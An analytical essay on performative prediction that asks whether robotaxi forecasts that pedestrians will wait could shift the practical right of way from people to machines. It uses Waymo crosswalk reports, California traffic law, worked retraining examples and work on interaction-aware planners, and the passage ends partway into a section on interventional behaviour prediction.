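# Performative prediction and the erosion of human right of way around AI

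## A robotaxi that predicts you will wait

In machine learning, a performative prediction is one that influences the outcome it predicts, because people respond to what the predictive system does. A self-driving vehicle is a simple example. Its software predicts what nearby pedestrians will do, and the vehicle moves accordingly. If it drives on because it predicts that a pedestrian will wait, the pedestrian has little choice but to wait. Over thousands of crossings, people might learn to wait out of habit, and the right to go first might pass from people to machines without anyone having decided that it should. People might instead learn that a cautious machine will always stop.

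In December 2024 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, reported on testing whether robotaxis from Waymo, an Alphabet company, would stop for him at a marked crosswalk on his street in San Francisco. He would take one step from the curb into the crosswalk, stop, and see whether the approaching car stopped. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, a summary of his article and video, he tried this more than 20 times and the cars stopped about three times in ten. He could find no pattern, as they stopped only sometimes in heavy or light traffic, when he had a companion, and when he had one foot out. They did stop when he darted into the road, but he did not think that was a proper way to use a crosswalk. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that the cars failed to stop for Fowler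 more than a dozen times in a week, which is roughly consistent with the Slashdot figures.

Waymo treated the matter as one of prediction. Slashdot reports that the company told Fowler its cars consider "signals of pedestrian intent", such as forward motion, and the speed and distance of other vehicles. It also said a car might not stop if the cars beside it were not yielding. Waymo acknowledged room for improvement but did not admit to breaking any law. Fowler objected that a company's skill at predicting him does not override a law that exists to protect him. Phil Koopman, who studies automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed that the cars should stop, and suggested that stopping conspicuously might encourage human drivers to do the same.

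Based on Waymo's description, Fowler's way of testing may explain part of his result. Someone who steps out and then stops to see what the car will do isn't moving forward at the moment when it would count, so he looks much like someone who doesn't want to cross. Being careful therefore gives the car stronger evidence that a pedestrian will wait than being reckless does.

One reporter's test at one crossing can illustrate the problem but can't measure how often robotaxis yield. Even if all twenty tries were alike and independent, six stops would fit a true stopping rate from about 12 to 54 percent. The crossing was also a hard one. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* gives the speed limit as 35 miles per hour and remarks that many human drivers also seemed to go straight through. Without a count of those drivers, the test can't show whether robotaxis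 yield more or less often than the traffic around them. Complaints have continued. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, describes a CNN review of records on hundreds of incidents, including alleged failures to yield to pedestrians. Waymo called the incidents a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

Crash records don't show whether cars or pedestrians give way. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* cites the company's own estimate of 92 percent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. These are large safety gains, but cars seldom hit pedestrians who always wait for them, so crash rates could be low whichever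 side gives way.

### Right of way in law, custom and practice

Section 525 of the California Vehicle Code (2024) defines right of way as "the privilege of the immediate use of the highway". Judges using the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 701. Definition of Right-of-Way* (2023) tell juries that to yield, or give way, is to let the other party go first. Under the international *Convention on Road Traffic*'s definition for vehicles meeting other vehicles, a driver who must give way may not continue if doing so might force the others to change speed or direction abruptly. Slowing, stopping and waiting therefore all count as giving way if they let the other party pass first.

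California Vehicle Code section 21950 requires drivers to yield to a pedestrian crossing in a marked crosswalk, or in an unmarked one at an intersection, and to slow down or do whatever else the pedestrian's safety requires. Pedestrians may not suddenly leave the curb into the path of a dangerously close car or needlessly hold up traffic. In 1980 a state appeal court called the pedestrian's right "preferential, but not absolute", in a passage that the Judicial Council reprints. There is some room to argue about whether the cars had to yield to Fowler, because that duty is owed to a person "crossing the roadway" and he had taken one step and halted. The driver's duty of care, however, covers any pedestrian within the crosswalk. Darting out, the tactic that did stop the cars, comes close to what the section forbids pedestrians to do.

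Fowler also complained that a computer driver in California could not get a meaningful traffic ticket. Police may now cite the company when one of its cars commits a moving violation, under rules that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Since 1 July 2026, the company has had to send each notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the incident as dangerous, according to the DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

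Drivers and pedestrians rely on custom for what the statutes don't cover. In the *California Driver's Handbook*, the DMV tells drivers that a pedestrian who makes eye contact is ready to cross and that they should yield. Drivers and pedestrians also use signals such as a wave or a flash of the headlights, which most people understand without having read a rule about them. A robotaxi has no driver to make eye contact with, so a pedestrian has to go by the car's movement or by whatever lights and displays its makers have fitted.

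The practical right of way belongs to whoever actually goes first. The DMV acknowledges that this can differ from the legal right of way when it warns drivers in the same handbook never to assume that others will yield to them. Law and practice can differ for years. At Fowler's crosswalk, the pedestrian had the better legal claim, but the robotaxis went first about seven times in ten. Human drivers had probably taken the practical right of way there before any robotaxi arrived. Anyone who claims that machines are eroding people's right of way therefore has to say whether the loss is in law, custom or practice, and what the situation was beforehand.

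### How the car forecasts, plans and learns

A driving system works in a repeating cycle. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, locate nearby road users. The system then forecasts where each of them will be over the next few seconds, and plans a path and speed for the car that fit those forecasts. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that both forecasts other road users' behaviour and generates possible paths for the car. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate layer of onboard software checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block one that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

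*Pedestrian Crossing Action Recognition and Trajectory Prediction with 3D Human Keypoints* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023), a paper from inside the company, describes a model that forecasts what a pedestrian will do, though the cars now on the road may work differently. The model takes in two seconds of a pedestrian's movement, the positions of the person's joints and the layout of the road. It classifies the person as crossing or not crossing and predicts a set of likely paths for the next four seconds. The researchers trained it on about two million examples, about 29 percent of which showed someone crossing, and the best version classified 98 percent of the test cases correctly. At 35 miles per hour, a car covers about 60 metres in four seconds. The planner can hold the car's speed over that distance if the person is predicted to stay on the curb, but needs to brake early if the person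 is predicted to walk out.

The accuracy figure is limited because people labelled the examples by what the pedestrian was doing. "Not crossing" includes both someone waiting for a friend and someone who would have crossed had the car slowed down.

Retraining means fitting the model again with newer recordings, so that its forecasts come to match them. Waymo says that automated tools select useful material from millions of miles of driving a week and other software labels it. The company then retrains its models, and simulation and a safety review follow before release. Plain replays are a poor test because the recorded traffic does not respond to what the car does, so Waymo also runs simulations in which the surrounding traffic reacts. The company once relied heavily on data from manual driving, but it wrote that by December 2025 its driverless mileage far exceeded the manual data. By now,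 many of the pedestrians in its records must have been reacting to a driverless car.

### The loop

A self-fulfilling forecast comes true at least partly because people act on it. The standard example is a bank run, in which customers hear that a bank will fail and drain it of cash by rushing to withdraw their money. A self-defeating forecast prevents what it predicts, as when a radio warning of a jam sends so many drivers by another route that the road stays clear. At a crosswalk, a forecast of waiting can fulfil itself within seconds, even if nobody has learned anything. The car predicts that the pedestrian will wait, so it keeps its speed. The pedestrian waits because the car hasn't slowed, and the recording shows a correct forecast.

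The worry about a gradual shift needs more than that single encounter. It needs a loop of four steps, each of which could fail.

1. A system acts on a forecast that people will wait. For this to be true, the forecast has to make a difference to whether the car slows. A car with a fixed rule to stop for anyone standing in a crosswalk would not qualify. Waymo's reply to Fowler is good evidence that the step is real for one large fleet, at least at some crossings.

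2. People learn to wait. They would have to meet such cars often enough to notice how they behave, and waiting would have to serve them better than pressing on. Fowler's experience could have taught him either lesson, since the cars mostly drove past when he paused and stopped when he darted out.

3. Their waiting enters the data. The fleet has to record these encounters, which its sensors do as a matter of course, and the developers have to train on them without marking that the car's own approach was the reason the person stayed put. Waymo's public account does not settle this. The cycle that Waymo describes starts from poor driving by its own cars, for which the company generates better alternatives, and that is a different thing from feeding every waiting pedestrian back into the forecasts.

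4. The retrained system forecasts more waiting. The extra waiting in the data would have to raise the forecast for people who do want to cross, and the car would then have to yield less, in spite of the onboard check against traffic laws and any other correction the developers apply. For now this step is conjecture.

All four would have to hold for the same cars and the same people. Even then, the shift might shrink with each round and settle at some level, a possibility that the theory of performative prediction formalizes. No published study appears to have followed the whole loop on a real street.

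### The rival expectation

Many writers on automated vehicles instead expect pedestrians to gain the advantage, because people can safely walk in front of a machine that never gets angry or distracted and whose makers dread hitting anyone. An article in Scientific American called the contest "crosswalk chicken", after the game in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses, and gave the advantage to the pedestrian. In one of its scenarios, people keep driving themselves because a car that stops for everybody is too slow. In another, the authorities respond with fences and new regulations, and liability for accidents falls mainly on pedestrians who break the rules. Pedestrians would then lose some of their legal right of way after gaining it in practice. More recently, Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* has treated the exploitation of robotaxis as a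 current problem that will cut profits and slow the spread of a safer kind of car.

There is some evidence for this view, most of it about what people say they would do. *Wait or cross?*, a 2026 paper on automated trucks, describes a 2022 questionnaire by Zhao and colleagues with 493 participants in Australia. By its summary, participants reported a significantly higher intention to cross in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones in risky situations, along with greater trust and a lower sense of risk. Behaviour at a test crossing also supports this view in at least a few cases. Three of the emergency stops in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) happened because participants were deliberately testing the human safety operator.

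By contrast, *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) reports that pedestrians yielded more often to automated vehicles than to human-driven ones. They yielded in 73.6 percent of encounters in which the automated vehicle was moving fast and the pedestrian slowly. It suggests that people may be wary of a machine whose decisions they do not yet understand. However, a learned model generated those encounters, so the figure describes simulated pedestrians. That wariness could also fade as the cars become common.

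The four steps would work just as well in reverse. Cars stop, people learn to walk out, the recordings show more people walking out, and the retrained system predicts more of it and brakes more readily. The direction depends on what people learn at the second step and on what the company wants from its cars. Waymo has since tried to make its cars "confidently assertive", according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025).

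## When a forecast changes the behaviour it forecasts

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because a forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did and so undermine itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, start from his argument and two replies from 1954. Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) wrote about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. All three concluded that a published forecast can alter the outcome and still come true.

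### The fixed-point argument

Grunberg and Modigliani separated private forecasts, which influence nobody, from public ones, which people hear and may act on. They described the reaction with a function R, where publishing a forecast P leads to the outcome R(P). A public forecast comes true when R(P) = P. Such a P is called a fixed point of R, and the 1954 papers used a theorem from topology to prove that one exists.

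When the forecast is a single number, we can show without topology that some forecast will match the result even after people react to it. For example, a pollster might publish a forecast of a candidate's share of the vote. If the forecast is 0 percent, the true share can't be lower, and if it is 100 percent, the true share can't be higher. As the published forecast rises from 0 to 100 percent, the true share therefore starts at or above it and ends at or below it. The two must be equal at some point, provided that the true share never jumps. This holds whether voters flock to the leader or rally to the underdog.

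This shows only that a correct forecast exists. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster would have to know R in full, including how far people believe the forecast, and so might never find the right one. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that in markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) still held that in most self-defeating cases at least one correct forecast exists in principle.

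A company can retrain its software repeatedly without knowing R. The 1954 papers did not address whether such retraining ever reaches a fixed point.

### The distribution map and the retraining theorem

Machine learning usually assumes that the data come from a fixed source, which the model describes but does not affect. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded the field, instead made the source depend on the model. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are written θ. The distribution map D assigns to each θ a probability distribution D(θ), which describes how people behave once that model is in use. The paper's first example is a bank whose model rates a borrower as risky. The bank then charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Recommender systems also fit the description, because their suggestions shape the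 choices that go into later training data.

A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model θ does on a single observation z. The performative risk of θ is the average loss over the behaviour that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(θ)

Changing θ therefore changes both the forecast and the behaviour it forecasts, which leads to two different standards for a good model. A model is performatively stable if no other model better fits the behaviour it has brought about, so retraining on data from that behaviour returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk when each model is judged on the behaviour it would itself bring about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers. At a stable point, the data a company collects give it no reason to change the model, even if another model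 would do better once people had adapted to it.

The main theorem gives a condition under which repeated retraining settles at a stable point. It uses three numbers.

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far behaviour moves when the model changes by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the least work it takes to turn one into the other, counting the amount of probability moved times how far it moves.
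- γ describes how strongly the loss curves upward around its lowest point. With a large γ, the data pin down the best model firmly.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when an observation or the model changes. With a large β, a small change in behaviour can pull the best-fitting model a long way.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model. A change in the model shifts behaviour by at most ε times as much, and a change in behaviour shifts the next model by at most β/γ times as much. Each round therefore multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is less than one.

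Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the conditions is missing. In their simplest case, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below a half, and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 for ever. There is no fixed point, because the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 at a half, where it would otherwise have equalled the forecast.

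### A worked example at a crosswalk

Let θ now be a single number, the forecast probability that a pedestrian at a certain crosswalk waits, and let p(θ) be the share who do wait once the cars act on θ. The higher θ is, the less the cars slow down. Suppose that

p(θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ

The numbers are invented. When θ is 0, the cars always give way, as if nobody will wait, but 30 percent of people still wait, perhaps because they are in no hurry. If the cars acted as if everyone would wait, 90 percent would.

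The company starts with recordings from cars that always gave way, so its first forecast is 0.3. It measures loss by squared error, (y − θ)², where y is 1 if the person waits and 0 if not. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is the share of people who waited, so each retraining sets θ to the latest value of p(θ).

| Forecast in use (θ) | Share who then wait, p(θ) | Expected squared error |
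|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.480 | 0.282 |
| 0.480 | 0.588 | 0.254 |
| 0.588 | 0.653 | 0.231 |
| 0.653 | 0.692 | 0.215 |
| 0.750 (stable point) | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| 1.000 (optimum) | 0.900 | 0.100 |

The forecast rises from 0.3 to 0.48, 0.588 and 0.653 and settles at 0.75, because 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75. Its distance from 0.75 shrinks by 40 percent each round and is less than one percentage point after eight. The theorem covers this case. The slope of the squared error is 2(θ − y), so γ and β are both 2 and their ratio is 1. The distance between two crowds is the difference between the shares who wait, so ε is 0.6.

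At the stable point the forecast is perfectly calibrated, because the cars give people a 75 percent chance of waiting and 75 percent of them wait. But the share who wait has risen from 30 percent to 75 percent, and the final recordings look just like those from a street where 75 percent of people had always preferred to wait. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, observes more generally that someone who saw only the data from a calibrated forecaster might take it for an excellent one with no influence.

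The company's error figures would encourage that mistake. On the old recordings, a forecast of 0.3 has an expected squared error of 0.21. On the road, the error rises to 0.282 because more people wait than the model predicted. Retraining then lowers it to 0.1875. An engineer could reasonably conclude that conditions on the road were new to the model and that retraining had adapted it well to them.

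The same theorem applies if pedestrians resist by waiting less as the cars become more assertive, for example with p(θ) = 0.9 − 0.6θ. Retraining from 0.3 would then overshoot to 0.72, drop to 0.468, and converge to 0.5625. The sensitivity is again 0.6, because ε measures only the size of the reaction. We therefore can't tell from convergence whether pedestrians will end up waiting more or less than before.

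### Learning and steering

If a share p of people wait, the expected squared error of the forecast θ is p(1 − θ)² + (1 − p)θ². Putting in p = 0.3 + 0.6θ and simplifying gives the performative risk:

PR(θ) = 0.30 − 0.20θ²

The error is 0.1875 at the stable point, but it is lowest, at 0.10, when θ is 1. That forecast is slightly too high, since it predicts that 100 percent of people will wait and only 90 percent do. Its error is still lower because people have become more alike, which makes them easier to predict.

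Retraining would move the forecast away from the optimum. On data in which 90 percent of people wait, a forecast of 0.9 has an error of 0.09, lower than the optimum's 0.10. But once people adapted to the new forecast, its error would be 0.138, and further retraining would bring the forecast back to 0.75.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the gap between the two standards to separate two ways of predicting well. Learning means fitting people's current behaviour, and steering means lowering the prediction error by changing that behaviour. Suppose the company raises its forecast from 0.75 straight to 1. Before anyone adapts, 75 percent still wait and the error rises from 0.1875 to 0.25, so the change is a mistake if judged as learning. Once people adapt, 90 percent wait and the error falls to 0.10. All of the gain comes from steering, which requires some power over people's behaviour, which they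 call performative power.

A company could steer people's behaviour without intending to, even though ordinary retraining doesn't search for the optimum. Suppose it tried slightly different forecasts on the road, gave people time to respond, and kept whichever had the lowest error. A forecast of 0.80 would replace 0.75 because its error would be 0.172 rather than 0.1875. Then 0.85 would replace 0.80, and the forecast would keep rising until it reached 1. Some optimization methods in the survey work similarly, testing small changes to a deployed model to see which direction lowers its performative risk. It is conjecture that any robotaxi company selects its software this way.

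A steering forecaster needn't favour waiting, either. If only 10 percent of people waited for cars that always gave way, so that p(θ) = 0.1 + 0.6θ, retraining would settle at 0.25, but the error would be lowest at θ = 0, so a steering forecaster's cars would give way to everyone. A company that minimises squared error steers people towards whichever behaviour it can make most uniform, which depends partly on their initial habits.

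The difference between stable and optimal forecasts matters less when people react weakly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how much the loss can vary between observations. In the running example, this bound is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the actual distance is 0.25. With a sensitivity of 0.1, the bound would be 0.1 and steering could achieve little.

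### When the starting point decides the outcome

A straight line with a slope below one has a single resting place, but people may not respond in a straight line. While few cars press on, most pedestrians might keep to the custom of walking out. Once many cars do, waiting might become the custom. An S-shaped curve describes such a change:

p(θ) = θ²(3 − 2θ)

This curve has fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1. Starting from a forecast of 0.45, successive rounds of retraining give 0.425, 0.389 and 0.336, and the forecast reaches about 0.02 after seven rounds. Starting from 0.55, they give 0.575, 0.611 and 0.664, and the forecast reaches about 0.98 after seven rounds. So 0.5 is a tipping point, and retraining moves any forecast below it towards 0 and any forecast above it towards 1.

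The theorem does not apply here, because the curve's steepest slope is 1.5, which puts ε above the limit of 1. The tipping point still counts as performatively stable, since retraining at exactly 0.5 returns 0.5. But it is not stable in the ordinary sense, because after a small push, retraining moves the forecast further away from 0.5 instead of back to it.

The performative risk for this curve is 4θ²(1 − θ)², which is zero at both ends and highest at 0.5. The forecast at the tipping point is therefore perfectly calibrated but has the largest error. Perdomo proves a general version of this result. He shows that a forecaster can always get close to calibration, even if a small change in the forecast makes people's reactions jump, by running an algorithm that revises its forecast after every observation and then choosing at random among the past forecasts. For instance, where retraining alternated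 between 1 and 0, choosing at random between a forecast just under 0.5 and one just over it would be right on average. Calibration leads to stability, but Perdomo also shows that a calibrated forecaster can have the highest possible performative risk.

With an S-shaped response, a difference of ten percentage points in the first data set can determine whether everyone on a street ends up waiting or nobody does. That difference may have little to do with what pedestrians want. A company might start above the tipping point if it trained on recordings of human drivers who seldom stopped, as may have been the case at Fowler's crosswalk, and below it if it trained on cars that always stopped. Its predictions would end up with zero error either way, so their accuracy could not show which outcome was better.

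### Distribution shift, strategic classification and Goodhart's law

Engineers call a change in the data after training distribution shift, and they usually respond by retraining the model. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) distinguish exogenous shifts, which have causes outside the model, from endogenous shifts, which result from the model's use. Both kinds could look the same in the recordings. If more people hurry across the crosswalk because a school has opened next to it, the shift is exogenous, and retraining adapts the cars to a change that would have happened anyway. The shift is endogenous if people wait because the cars have stopped slowing down, and in that case retraining is part of the cause.

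Strategic classification is the study of people who change what a model measures about them to get a better decision, as when a loan applicant changes the number of credit lines he holds. Each person weighs the benefit of a better decision against the difficulty of making the change. Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a special case of performative prediction and used it for their simulations, which started from the credit records of 18,357 people and let each simulated borrower adjust three of ten features. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the features were hard to change, but failed to converge when they were easy to change. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), strategic models start from what people want, whereas performative prediction starts from the assumption that behaviour responds smoothly to the model. Performative prediction therefore covers both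 a pedestrian who strategically leans forward so that the car will expect him to cross and one who has given up and stands back without trying to influence the forecast.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the work since 2020, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) warn against equating performative prediction with this law. Drivers who follow a navigation system onto the quickest road can congest it without wanting to defeat the forecast. The crosswalk example differs further from Goodhart's law because the forecast becomes more reliable as people adapt to it, so anyone checking whether it had stopped working would find nothing wrong.

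### Memory, missing data and different kinds of people

In their original framework, Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying a given model always produces the same behaviour, whatever came before. This assumption fits habit poorly, and the second step of the loop depends on habit. In the running example, waiting would drop to 30 percent as soon as a company went back to θ = 0. The assumption therefore rules out a loss of the right of way that outlasts the software that caused it.

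Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an extension by Brown and colleagues that adds memory. It replaces the distribution map with a transition map, which takes the current model and people's current behaviour and returns their behaviour in the next period. An outcome is then stable only if people have stopped adapting and the model is the best fit to what they do.

Suppose that in each period people move only a fifth of the way from their current behaviour to 0.3 + 0.6θ, and that the company retrains every period. Waiting rises from 30 percent to 33.6, 36.9 and 40.0 percent, and reaches about 55 percent after ten periods, compared with almost 75 percent without memory. Waiting still approaches 75 percent eventually, but the forecast is never more than 3.6 percentage points out, so each retraining looks like a minor correction. This is a mild kind of memory, since people unlearn waiting as easily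 as they learn it. If they learned it quickly and unlearned it slowly, for example because parents had taught their children to stand back from robotaxis, much of the waiting might persist for years after the company restored the old software.

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework also can't define the effect of introducing a model where there was none before, because it only compares one deployed model with another. The running example avoids this problem by assuming that earlier traffic behaved like cars that always give way. Many human drivers on real streets did not give way, so a modelled change from 30 to 75 percent does not estimate what robotaxis would do to an existing street.

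No one seems to know what a real distribution map looks like. A company can retrain its model without knowing the map, but it would need the map to find the optimum or to know in advance whether there is a tipping point. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a map from real deployments. Such a record would cover only the models that someone had tried, and collecting it could be very expensive or even unethical. Researchers instead invent the reaction, often by adding it to a real data set, as in the credit simulations. The theorems are proved, but their application to pedestrians is still a theoretical model.

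Pedestrians also can't see θ, only whether the car slows down. According to the survey, people are more likely to react to what a model does than to its exact parameters, so the real sensitivity could be much smaller than 0.6. For instance, Waymo's onboard check against traffic laws might make a car stop regardless of its forecast, in which case pedestrians would learn very little from a rise in θ.

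A single curve for everybody can hide differences in how much people change. The line 0.3 + 0.6θ might describe a crowd in which everyone responds alike, or the average of two equal halves, one following 0.1 + 0.9θ and the other 0.5 + 0.3θ. At the stable point, the first half would have gone from waiting 10 percent of the time to 77.5 percent, and the second from 50 to 72.5 percent. The forecasts, errors and overall rise in waiting would be the same as in the uniform crowd, although the bolder first half had given up far more than the second.

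Differences between people can also determine whether the process settles. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe work by Jagadeesan and colleagues on strategic models that assume everyone is the same perfectly rational type. The stable points of these models disappear if even a small fraction of people don't act strategically. Models that allow for some noise in how people respond give more robust conclusions.

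Palacio-Vera's model has two types of people, "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. He uses traffic jams as an example of hermit behaviour and bank runs as an example of tracker behaviour. With a substantial share of hermits, behaviour settles at a steady level, and a correct public forecast is possible wherever a correct private one is. When nearly everyone is a tracker, expectations are self-fulfilling, so a public forecast that people fully believe can come true even where no private forecast could have been correct. The S-shaped curve fits a street of trackers, where people wait because others do. No one has measured which type is more common at crosswalks with robotaxis.

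### The objection to seeking equilibrium

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, reject the search for stable points and call instead for "continuous institutional engagement". Drawing on fifteen years of applied work in government and public policy, they argue that performativity is the basic condition of all applied machine learning, and that researchers have mistakenly treated it as a technical problem to be solved. In their view, the best model keeps changing as the model and its surroundings change each other, so an institution should ask whether a model improves on current practice. They also argue that the people with a stake in the model should choose its aims.

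The purpose of a forecast is sometimes to change what happens, which supports this view. A hospital predicts which patients will be readmitted so that it can help them and prevent the readmissions. Fybish and Susnjak report that the philosopher Donal Khosrowi has described two attitudes to performativity, welcoming it where it does good and trying to cancel it out. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the first may let values shape models in ways that damage their credibility and the second may lose real benefits.

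The crosswalk example partly supports De Unánue and Sobrino. A forecast of 0.75 is stable and calibrated there, but neither property bears on whether 75 percent of people ought to be waiting. It would still be a mistake to stop calculating equilibria, because that is how we know that waiting would more than double and that, with an S-shaped response, a small early correction could achieve what would later take a much larger one. An institution that wants to stay engaged needs such calculations to know when its engagement would make a difference.

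The theory doesn't require accuracy to be the goal, either. Perdomo notes that the loss function can reward or penalize outcomes themselves. Suppose the company adds a penalty c to its loss for every person who waits. The performative risk becomes 0.30 − 0.20θ² + c(0.3 + 0.6θ), and once c is above one third, the optimum moves from θ = 1 to θ = 0, where the cars always give way. The penalty would not change the result of ordinary retraining, because the number of people who waited in existing recordings is the same whatever forecast the company fits to them. The forecast would still settle at 0.75. For the penalty to have any effect, the company would have to estimate how people would respond to a forecast it had not yet used.

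## Learning from behaviour the system has already shaped

A company that wanted to know how people would respond to bolder cars would probably start with its recordings. But the driver, human or software, had watched each pedestrian before deciding whether to go. The recordings in which the car went therefore mostly show people who looked likely to wait, and they make pedestrians in general seem more willing to wait than they are.

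### Planners that count on a reaction

Some planners forecast where everyone else will go without modelling how people respond to the car, then treat those forecasts as fixed and plan a path around them. In dense traffic this makes the car overly cautious, because the plan never relies on anyone making room. In the extreme case the car can't move at all, which roboticists call the frozen robot problem.

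Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, proposed that the car should plan with the reaction in mind. It chooses its own actions u_R to maximise

R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

where x is the traffic situation, R_R measures how good the outcome is for the car, and u_H* is what the human driver would do in response to u_R. The researchers modelled the human as someone who also picks the best action by a measure of their own, which they estimated from people's driving. A car that treats the human as a moving obstacle merges behind. The new planner merged in front, because it expected the human to brake. It also blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get the other driver to go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres. Tests with human participants suggested that the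 planner could change what real drivers did.

The last manoeuvre shows that a car can use its influence to give way. Whether it does so depends on the goal its designers set. In practice, that goal has mostly been to make progress along the road. Sadigh's overview of this work, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the resulting cars as more assertive, more efficient and "in many settings safer".

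She also describes the planning problem as a leader-follower game, in which the car moves and the human adapts. This structure can lead the planner to overestimate how readily people will give way. If the modelled human minds a collision far more than a delay, he will brake for almost anything the car does, even when a real driver would be unwilling to. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, warn that such planners may lean towards "overly aggressive behavior" for this reason. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) had already observed that cars were becoming more aggressive as researchers adopted game-theoretic planning, and proposed making courtesy part of the car's objective. It also found that courtesy helped to explain recorded human driving, so a model of purely selfish drivers is incomplete.

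### Why the logs show 88 percent when only 60 percent would wait

Recorded data can produce the same overconfidence even if nobody assumes that people always adapt. Suppose half of the pedestrians at a crosswalk are hesitant and wait 95 percent of the time when a car goes. The other half are determined and wait only 25 percent of the time. Human drivers are good at telling the two groups apart, so they go in 90 percent of encounters with hesitant people and 10 percent of encounters with determined people. These numbers are invented, but we would expect this pattern from any competent driver.

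| | Hesitant | Determined | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Encounters in which the driver goes | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Pedestrians who wait in those encounters | 855 | 25 | 880 |
| Pedestrians who would wait if every driver went | 950 | 250 | 1,200 |

The logs contain 1,000 encounters in which the driver went, and the pedestrian waited in 880 of them, or 88 percent. If every driver had gone, 1,200 of the 2,000 pedestrians would have waited, which is only 60 percent. The 88 percent is a conditional forecast, meaning that it describes what people did when a car happened to go. The 60 percent is an interventional forecast, which describes what they would do if something made the car go regardless of who was there. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, these are P(wait | go) and P(wait | do(go)):

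P(wait | go) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.88

P(wait | do(go)) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.60

The pedestrians behave the same way in both lines, and only the weights differ. Hesitant people are the pedestrians in 90 percent of the encounters in which drivers went, but they are only half of the people at the crosswalk.

If a planner can't tell the two kinds of people apart and goes whenever the forecast of waiting is above 80 percent, it would go every time at a forecast of 88 percent. Forty people in every hundred would then step out, rather than the 12 implied by the forecast. Human drivers had avoided most of those conflicts by judging when people were determined and giving way to them, but the model learned only from the results and can't make that judgment.

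Retraining might correct this quickly, but only if developers record what the car set out to do before the pedestrian responded. If the car sets out to go first in 100 encounters, 60 pedestrians will wait and 40 will step out, making it brake. Developers who count only the encounters in which the car ended up going first will leave out those 40 and calculate that 100 percent of pedestrians wait, instead of 60 percent.

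Even the correct figure describes pedestrians with their present habits. If they learn to wait because the cars always go, the 60 percent will rise, just as p(θ) rose with θ in the running example. Correcting the forecast therefore removes a false belief about people without stopping the feedback loop. It could even strengthen the loop if a company wanted to steer pedestrians, because the company would need an accurate interventional forecast.

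### How a forecast can use the future

*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) drew attention to this distinction in driving. It responded to conditional behaviour prediction, a method that *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes as a way to answer the question "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" The model receives the car's whole future path and forecasts how other road users will move. Developers train it on recordings, in which that path is already known.

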